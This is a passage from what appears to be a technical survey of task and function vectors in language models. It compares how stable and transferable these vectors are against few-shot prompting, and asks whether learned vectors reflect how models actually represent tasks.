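Few-shot accuracy still varies in recent tests. When Woo and colleagues ran each few-shot prompt with five random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy on paraphrase recognition was 14.2 points for Qwen 3.5 0.8B and 1.6 points for the much larger Gemma 2 27B.

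### What averaging can cancel

Suppose that the vector recorded from prompt $m$ is a sum of four parts:

$$v_m = \tau + f + w + \epsilon_m$$

Here $\tau$ comes from the task, $f$ from the template, $w$ from the label wording, and $\epsilon_m$ from the particular examples and their order. Averaging over $M$ prompts with the same template and labels gives

$$\bar v = \tau + f + w + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\epsilon_m$$

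If the $\epsilon_m$ are independent, they largely cancel. But $f$ and $w$ are the same in every prompt, so they don't cancel at all. This does no harm, and may even help, when the queries use the same template and labels, but it becomes a problem when they use different ones.

Averaging may not fully remove the effect of the choice of examples either. If all the prompts draw on the same 30 examples, averaging removes the effect of their order but keeps whatever is peculiar to those 30.

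### Standard deviations across runs

Kwon and colleagues drew new demonstrations for each of five runs but kept the same template and labels for each dataset. Woo and colleagues' seeds must also have changed the demonstrations or their order, because few-shot scores varied between seeds even on datasets small enough for them to use every test question. The table gives each method's standard deviation in points, averaged over datasets. Its first two columns of figures come from Kwon and colleagues and the other three from Woo and colleagues.

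| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Function vector | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Iterative Vectors | – | – | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| ICV | – | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Replaced state | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| I2CL, default | 0.4 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| I2CL, calibrated | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
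| Linear task vector | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| SITE | – | – | 2.8 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Attention-Patching | – | – | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The function vector and Iterative Vectors varied less than few-shot prompting in every column where they appear. The formula predicts this, because both methods combine activations from many prompts or batches. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, averaged the function vector's head outputs over 20 trials.

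A small standard deviation can also mean that a method does very little. Zero-shot prompting has a standard deviation of zero because it has no demonstrations to vary. Default I2CL raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy by only three points, so its results had little room to vary. The function vector had large effects on some datasets. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on question types from 62.0% to 81.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But it also consistently lowered Qwen 3.5 0.8B's accuracy on common-sense questions, from 49.0% to 26.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

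Fitting can make a method less stable. Calibrating I2CL's coefficients increased the average standard deviation on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.4 to 3.2 points, and on question types from 0.5 to 9.1. Calibration uses the same few dozen demonstrations as the context vector, so a poor sample can affect both.

### When a vector varies more than the prompt

On Llama 3.2 3B, the replaced state had a standard deviation of 13.1 points on MRPC, the paraphrase dataset, compared with 7.1 for few-shot prompting. On CB, a small test of whether one text follows from another, the standard deviations were 19.1 and 4.6. These two datasets account for most of the difference in the table. Without them, the model's average standard deviation is 1.8 for the replaced state and 1.6 for few-shot prompting.

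A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third. If the true standard deviations were equal and the scores roughly normal, a ratio as large as the one on MRPC would arise about one time in eight, and one as large as the ratio on CB about one time in a hundred. The CB result is less surprising than that suggests, because it is the largest of 12 ratios.

The variation on MRPC probably reflects a preference for one label more than an ability to recognise paraphrases. About 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that can't tell the difference would score anywhere from 32% to 68%, depending on how often it answers "paraphrase". The replaced state averaged 40.9% and few-shot prompting 50.7%, both inside that range. On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, few-shot prompting instead varied more, with a standard deviation of 14.2 compared with 6.9 for the replaced state.

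SITE scored exactly 68.4% in every run on four of the five models, but probably only because it gave every pair the same answer.

The linear task vector varies for a different reason. It is trained to imitate one particular few-shot prompt, so a poor choice of demonstrations affects it too, and its own fitting error adds to the variation. On the task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, its standard deviation with Llama 3.1 8B was 11.4 points, compared with 5.3 for few-shot prompting.

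Results seem to vary less when the matrix is fitted to steadier few-shot predictions. When Kwon and colleagues fitted the matrix for Qwen 2.5 7B to the few-shot predictions of the 72-billion-parameter model, the average standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.1 points. The larger model's few-shot results varied by 1.6 points on average, and the smaller model's by 2.6.

Task vectors also varied more than demonstrations on tasks with longer answers. On school mathematics with Llama 3.2 3B, the standard deviation of scores across three runs, averaged over five prompt lengths, was 2.7 points for Attention-Patching and 1.7 for demonstrations. On writing sentences from given words, it was 6.2 for the linear task vector and 1.2 for demonstrations. Zero-shot scores, which use no demonstrations, also varied by 0.7 points on mathematics, so the choice of demonstrations can't explain all of the variation.

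### SITE from 1 prompt or 50

Park and colleagues tested the effect of averaging directly by building SITE's stored activations from either one ten-shot prompt or 50. The choice made little difference to average accuracy but a clear difference to how much the benchmark scores varied over three seeds:

| Standard deviation in points | Ten-shot | SITE, 1 prompt | SITE, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
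| 57 function-vector tasks | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| ANLI | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.72 |

With one prompt, SITE varied more than ten-shot prompting on all four benchmarks. With 50, it varied less on three of them.

With activations averaged over 50 prompts, the standard deviation fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It would have fallen by a factor of about 7 if the prompts were the only source of variation, so something else must also differ between seeds, most likely the training of the head weights. In that case, recording activations from more prompts would make the results only slightly more stable.

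These figures are much smaller than SITE's in the table of averages because each is the spread of a benchmark's overall score, in which chance gains on one task can offset chance losses on another. If the 57 tasks varied independently and by similar amounts, the spread on a single task would be about 7.5 times as large, or roughly 4.5 points with one prompt and 1.4 with 50. The comparison would also favour ten-shot prompting if every test query had its own random demonstrations, because good and bad draws would then offset each other within a single run.

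### From one template to another

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether vectors survive a change of template. The study covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task has eight templates, including "The opposite of hot is", "antonym(hot) =", "What is the antonym of hot?" and "Antonym relation: hot maps to". The vector is the average last-token state with demonstrations minus the average without. (Nadaf calls it a function vector, although the method selects no heads.)

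Each vector went into prompts with its own template and with the other seven. That makes 56 transfers per task and 4,032 in all. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies on the nine tasks where the vectors worked at all were:

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
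| Colours of objects | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Upper case | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 35.7% | 34.0% |

Changing the template lowered scores by about four points on average. The similarity of the templates made no measurable difference, with vectors scoring 42.4% when both templates had the same style (two questions, for instance) and 43.8% when the styles differed. The quality of the source template mattered much more. Templates that gave strong vectors for their own prompts also gave strong ones for prompts in other templates, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. The large drop on Spanish came from a few templates that gave weak vectors.

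These results are encouraging, but the test is easy because every template names or describes the task. A prompt such as "antonym(hot) =" already specifies the task, so the vector might only need to make the model answer promptly and in the right form. This would fit Nadaf's finding that steering worked best on tasks where the model already did well zero-shot. The accuracies are also for the best layer and strength, which a user could not choose in advance for an unfamiliar template.

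### From one format to another

*Causality ≠ Invariance* makes a larger change. It compares open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The tasks are seven relations between words, such as antonyms and causes, and the models are two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. But function vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, although most of the pairs compared represented different relations. If the formula's parts are mutually orthogonal, these similarities mean that the format accounts for most of the vector's squared length and the relation for much less.

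The study therefore also builds *concept vectors*, which sum the outputs of heads chosen for consistency across formats. To score a head, it calculates how similar the head's outputs are for every pair of prompts. The score is the rank correlation between this similarity and whether the two prompts share a relation, regardless of their format. The study selects the heads with the highest scores.

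To compare the two kinds of vector, the experimenters gave the models ambiguous prompts. Each contained three examples of one relation, say antonyms, and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a new word. Without help, the models tended to translate. When the word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector changed the next-token probabilities as follows, in percentage points:

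| Format the vector came from | Function vector's largest effects | Concept vector's largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The two fragments in the French row are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French antonyms of "salty". Answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with the bracket. The function vector therefore carried over the language or layout of its source, either along with the relation or instead of it. Brumley and colleagues had seen a similar failure when the ICV made a model repeat the answer label.

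Across all the tests, function vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed. But concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already illustrated but could not introduce a new one, so they can't replace demonstrations.

A further experiment suggests that function-vector heads can carry some of the task across formats. The experimenters recorded the output of single heads on prompts in one format and restored it on corrupted prompts in another. The best head recorded on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct answer on open-ended English prompts by 23 percentage points. In the opposite direction, the best head added only 2 points. A corrupted open-ended prompt still shows the model what an answer should look like,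 so the head only has to supply the relation. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model also has to compare the options, and a change at the last token may come too late for that.

The difference from Nadaf's results probably comes from how much the prompts changed. Nadaf reworded an open-ended query but kept the answer the same, whereas changing the language or switching to multiple choice requires a different answer. Nadaf also found that, once the task was known, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer accuracy. Near-orthogonal vectors are therefore weak evidence of failure by themselves. The bracket and the French answers are stronger evidence because they show what the vector made the model do.

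### Order and label wording

The standard deviations above do not isolate the effect of order, because each new draw of demonstrations changes the examples as well as their order. Isolating it would require shuffling one fixed set of demonstrations. Order cannot affect I2CL's context vector, the ICV or Batch-ICL, because these methods process each demonstration separately. The replaced state, the linear task vector and Attention-Patching depend on prompts with several demonstrations in sequence, so order can affect them.

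The evidence on label wording is indirect. The function vector's push towards French answers suggests that it stores something about how the answers are worded. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also changed the multiple-choice answers from letters to the words themselves, and the function vectors still grouped by format, so the letters were not what set the multiple-choice vectors apart. Neither result shows how a sentiment vector recorded with the labels "positive" and "negative" would perform with "good" and "bad". A vector that makes the original labels more likely would probably do badly.

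The template and format tests cover mean-difference, function and concept vectors, and their results may not extend to methods that fit weights or a matrix. For example, a new template would change the query's last hidden state, so the linear task vector's matrix would receive inputs unlike those it was fitted on. SITE's head weights are also trained on prompts in one template. The formula suggests that mixing several templates when recording the activations and fitting the weights would help in both cases, because the template's effect would average out as the examples' effect does. That should work for rewordings like Nadaf's, where the vectors already transfer well. It is less promising for a switch to multiple choice, where the vectors are nearly orthogonal and so have little in common for an average to preserve.

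## What do the gains suggest about how a model represents a task?

At a place in Llama 3.1 8B where both original recipes scored under 38%, Yang and colleagues trained a single vector that scored 83.5%. There are at least three possible explanations, and each implies something different about the model:

- The model holds the task in one compact vector, which the first recipes recorded badly. A cleaner recording at the same place should then close most of the gap.
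- The model spreads the task over many tokens, layers or heads, so any single recording misses part of it. Injecting in more places should then help, especially on tasks with several parts.
- Training finds a direction that the later layers respond to but that plays no part when the model reads demonstrations. The vector then shows what the model can be made to do, but not how it learns from examples.

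More than one of these explanations can be true. Bad recording clearly explains some of the gap, because cleaner recording helps even without training on answers. In the state-vector tests on Llama 2 7B, averaging over seven arrows closed about half the gap between the replaced state and ten-shot prompting.

### What the later layers do with a learned vector

A head that attends to the last token adds a multiple of $W_O W_V\theta$ to its output, where $\theta$ is the injected vector. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is the main route to the answer by adding up the contributions of all later heads:

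$$\hat\theta_{OV} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} W_O W_V\,\theta$$

They scaled this sum to the length of $\theta$ and injected it in place of $\theta$. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored much of the accuracy gain. A similar sum for the feed-forward networks restored far less, and adding it to the heads' sum brought no further improvement.

The heads' sum also worked in four other models, but it failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. These failures are hard to interpret because the sum is a crude substitute. It weights every head equally, regardless of how much each attends to the last token, and it inserts the contributions of all later layers at one early point.

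Removing heads gave more consistent results. Yang and colleagues injected the vector and scored each later head by multiplying the size of its output by how sensitive the correct answer's probability was to that output. In all eight models, zeroing the outputs of the top 10% of heads lowered accuracy far more than zeroing those of a random 10%. Many of these top heads are just after the injection layer, and they attend more than other heads to the end of the prompt, where the vector is. But this test used zero-shot prompts with the vector injected, so it doesn't show that the same heads matter when the model reads demonstrations.

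### A nearly linear path to the output

The layers after the injection contain many nonlinear steps, but their combined effect on the vector might still be close to multiplication by one matrix:

$$h_{\text{final}}(\text{with } \theta) - h_{\text{final}}(\text{without}) \approx W\theta$$

To fit $W$, Yang and colleagues added random noise half as long as $\theta$ to the vector and recorded how the final state changed. They did this on SST-2, where the answers are "positive" and "negative". If $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the output directions of these two words, then the vector that most raises their combined score, for a given length, points along

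$$\hat\theta = W^\top\left(u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}}\right)$$

Injecting $\hat\theta$ worked about as well as injecting the learned vector at most layers. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the path is largely linear.

The formula for $\hat\theta$ raises both words and contains nothing to separate good reviews from bad ones. If that is enough, the result suggests that on this task the learned vector mainly makes the model answer with one of the two words, and the query's own state determines which one.

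This conclusion is tentative because $\hat\theta$ may still contain much of $\theta$. All the samples were noisy copies of $\theta$, and there were apparently fewer than a thousand of them for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Yang and colleagues' proof that the fit is accurate assumes many more samples.

They then split $W$ into a stretch and a rotation. Suppose $\theta$ is (1, 0) and the label words lie along (0, 1). A quarter turn would point $\theta$ at the label words, while stretching it to (3, 0) would leave its direction unchanged. Vectors trained for early layers decode into unrelated tokens, but after the rotation alone they decode into words related to the task. Vectors trained for late layers already point towards the label words, and the remaining layers mostly change their length.

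In Llama 3.1 8B, the switch between these two patterns happens between layers 18 and 20. The hidden states of a few-shot prompt begin to align with the label words at about the same depth, so the vector and the demonstrations may rely on the same computation in the later layers. The fading rotation is weaker evidence, because the residual stream carries the vector forward unchanged and a vector injected near the end has few layers left to rotate it.

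### Labels or skills?

Transfer between tasks shows more directly what a vector contains. SNLI and RTE need the same skill, but the vector that Yang and colleagues trained on SNLI scored only 46.21% on RTE, close to guessing between their two shared labels, and almost zero on the other five tasks. A vector trained on capitals did not transfer to any other task.

The SNLI and RTE vectors also point in moderately similar directions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the tasks' shared labels. Much of a classification task's vector therefore seems to specify the possible answers.

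That explanation can't fully account for tasks with many different answers. Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English into French and another to turn masculine words into feminine ones. They added the two and tested the sum on pairs such as "actor → actrice", where it scored well above both zero-shot and few-shot prompting. A fixed list of labels couldn't produce this result, so these vectors appear to encode operations that the model can combine.

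### Does a task vector act like one demonstration?

Dong and colleagues propose that the original task vector stands in for a single demonstration. In the version of their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they call this idea "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations".

Their argument starts from the gradient-descent formula for a simplified transformer, which multiplies the query $q$ by the matrix $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the demonstrations' inputs and outputs. When the prompt also contains arrows, the first layer stores a blend of all the demonstrations at each one:

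$$\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Injecting this blend into a zero-shot prompt gives the later layers a single demonstration to learn from. The prediction becomes

$$\left(\bar y\,\bar x^\top\right) q = \bar y\left(\bar x^\top q\right)$$

so every answer is a multiple of $\bar y$. This is the rank-one limit. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from single examples, which fits the blending step but does not test the limit.

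The limit predicts failure on tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b". A matrix $W$ for such a task must satisfy $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. If $W$ has rank one, both $x$ and $y$ are multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

and $c$ must be 1 or −1. Only copying and negation are possible.

Dong and colleagues tested this with ten demonstrations on LLaMA 7B:

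| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse | Few-shot, both mixed | Vector, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |
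| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

The vector failed on the mixed tasks and worked on the two exceptions, if finding an antonym counts as a kind of negation. Few-shot prompting also struggled with mixed translation, so letter case is the clearest example.

A simpler explanation fits the same results. The experimenter records the arrow's state on a dummy query such as "c →", which calls for a capital letter. The state may therefore already encode "make it upper case", which would be right for about half of the test queries. Dong and colleagues report that the vector gave the correct letter but confused the case, as both explanations would predict. Copying and finding an antonym need the same instruction in both directions, so they would be exceptions under this explanation too. Sorting the errors by the direction of the dummy query would help distinguish the two explanations.

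The rank-one limit also can't apply literally to a full language model. Task vectors work well for naming capitals, even though the vectors for "Lima" and "Oslo" are not multiples of a single vector. The model already knows the capitals, so the limit could apply only to what it has to learn from the demonstrations.

### Testing several vectors

Dong and colleagues also injected vectors into few-shot prompts on LLaMA 13B, either at the last arrow only or at every arrow. Each vector came from a different ten-shot prompt. The averages, in per cent, were:

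| Demonstrations left in the prompt | All tasks: no vector | All tasks: one vector | All tasks: every arrow | Two-way tasks: no vector | Two-way tasks: one vector | Two-way tasks: every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 72.3 | – | 8.3 | 50.7 | – |
| 1 | 58.1 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

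With the vector and no demonstrations in the prompt, the model scored 72.3%, about the same as with two real demonstrations and 14 points higher than with one. In the small transformers that Dong and colleagues trained, a vector helped about as much as one demonstration. The larger model's result is still compatible with their proposal, because a blend of ten examples could well be more informative than one random example.

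Using several vectors helped most on the two-way tasks, as the proposal predicts, but only by one to two points. The extra vectors also came from extra prompts, so the model received information from more demonstrations. Injecting a single vector, averaged over the same prompts, at every arrow would show whether having different vectors matters.

### Do complex tasks need more than one vector?

The largest test of single vectors is QUITEAFEW, the collection of 3,096 tasks by Tikhonov and colleagues. They started from the instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, and used language models to write at least 30 input-output pairs for each task. In each trial, they extracted the vector from six pairs and a dummy query, then tested it on one further example. A language model graded the format and correctness of each answer from 0 to 10, and a human grader agreed closely with it on a sample of 50.

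The single vector often came close to few-shot prompting on one-step tasks, such as translating a sentence into French or naming a headline's topic, but did badly on many multi-step tasks. When asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, Llama 3 8B labelled each item correctly with demonstrations but only repeated the list with the vector. Qwen 3 8B showed the same split between one-step and multi-step tasks. Format scores were higher than correctness scores, so the vector often conveyed what an answer should look like but not how to find it.

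These failures could mean that the vector lacks part of the task, or that the information is there but buried in noise. The car-description test, in which the model writes a record of each car's colour, city and model, looks for the missing part in the states at the matching points of the last demonstration's answer. Over 100 descriptions, the average probabilities of the correct token were:

| Next token | No injection | One vector before the answer | State from the matching point |
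|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

In one example, the state recorded just before "green" made the model write "gray", the colour in the new description. So the state carried an instruction to give the colour, rather than the word "green" itself. This is good evidence that the model forms separate instructions as it writes, though it comes from a single artificial task. It doesn't show that one vector is too small for the whole task, because Tikhonov and colleagues did not train a vector on the complete records.

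Work on other models supports the idea that these instructions appear only when needed. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. A simple classifier could identify the task from the hidden state at almost any formatting token after the first example. But moving a hidden state into a zero-shot prompt generally made the model perform the task only if the state came from the colon just before an answer. When an answer combined different subtasks, the vector from that colon supported only the first. On two counting tasks, models given vectors from 32-shot prompts reached less than half of their few-shot accuracy.

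A model's representation of a task can also be spread across the demonstrations. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, used rules that no single example can define, such as "answer 1 if the string has more than five characters, otherwise 0". On the simplest version, LLaMA 7B scored 78% with demonstrations and 61% with an averaged task vector, where guessing would give 50%. When the experimenters copied the states from all the demonstrations' answer tokens into a prompt with random answers, the model scored 66%. This method beat the averaged vector on four of the five versions.

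Zheng and colleagues also reset the answer-token states in an ordinary few-shot run, and accuracy fell gradually, which is evidence that the model uses those states when it reads demonstrations. On capitals, by contrast, the information seemed to start at the answer tokens and then converge on a single vector in later layers. One vector therefore seems to describe fairly well how the model handles capitals, but poorly how it handles rules that it has to infer by combining several examples.

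The same may be true of attention heads. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (2026), Pham, Segeler and colleagues found that, for vectors taken from instructions, distributed injection at each head was more accurate than simple aggregation. This gain is hard to interpret, though, because Park and colleagues showed that trained head weights can make even random vectors effective.

### A vector can work without being what the model uses

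Suppose the model's score for "Lima" is the sum of two numbers in the last token's state, and demonstrations change the state from (0, 0) to (3, 0). Injecting (0, 3) raises the score by the same amount, so it is enough to produce the answer, even though demonstrations never change the second number. An injection test alone can't distinguish (0, 3) from (3, 0).

Beating few-shot prompting doesn't distinguish them either. Injecting (0, 5) would score higher than the demonstrations, and so would injecting (5, 0), which is the model's own direction at greater strength. A higher score shows only that the vector doesn't copy the demonstrations' effect exactly. Kwon and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a fixed vector copies that effect, since the effect varies between queries.

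Many directions can have the same effect. Nadaf cites an experiment by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors, all of which produced the same behaviour. It seems unlikely that a model ordinarily uses all of them. When Yang and colleagues trained a vector five times for each task, the five were fairly similar, but this doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it is given demonstrations. Every run trained against the same later layers, which could favour the same direction either way.

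Reading the hidden states can't settle it either, because failing to decode an answer is weak evidence that it is absent. Nadaf decoded the states of zero-shot prompts into words at every layer and found ten combinations of task and model where the correct answer hardly ever appeared, although a vector could still steer the model to it. A small neural network trained to read the states found the answer in five of the ten.

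A better experiment would change the few-shot run itself. The experimenter would train a vector $\theta$ on zero-shot prompts and scale it to length 1 to get a direction $u$. For each few-shot prompt, a control prompt would contain the same demonstrations with their answers shuffled. The experimenter would then run the few-shot prompt but give its state the control's value along $u$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{few}} - \left(u^\top h_{\text{few}} - u^\top h_{\text{control}}\right)u$$

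If the model relies on this direction, accuracy should fall towards the control's. Changes of the same size along random directions would show how much accuracy falls under any disturbance.

Even this test can mislead, so the experimenter should also measure how much of the change from $h_{\text{control}}$ to $h_{\text{few}}$ lies along $u$. In the two-number example, training from zero would probably find (1.5, 1.5), because both numbers raise the score equally. Removing everything along that direction from the few-shot state (3, 0) leaves (1.5, −1.5), and the score drops to zero. The vector would appear to be exactly what the model uses, although its second number plays no part in the few-shot run. In this example, half of the change's squared length lies along $u$.

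A large drop in accuracy and a large overlap would be evidence that the model uses a compact task vector. If accuracy fell only after removing directions at many tokens and layers, the task representation would be spread across them. If accuracy did not fall even then and the overlap was small, training would probably have found a direction that the model does not use when it learns the task from demonstrations.

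Accuracy might also survive the removal of one direction because the model keeps backup copies of the information. In the simplified transformers that Dong and colleagues studied, the vectors at the arrows do not normally improve predictions. They become useful when training randomly drops tokens, because they preserve information that would otherwise be lost. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the test while disrupting the demonstrations' other tokens before concluding that the model never uses the vector.
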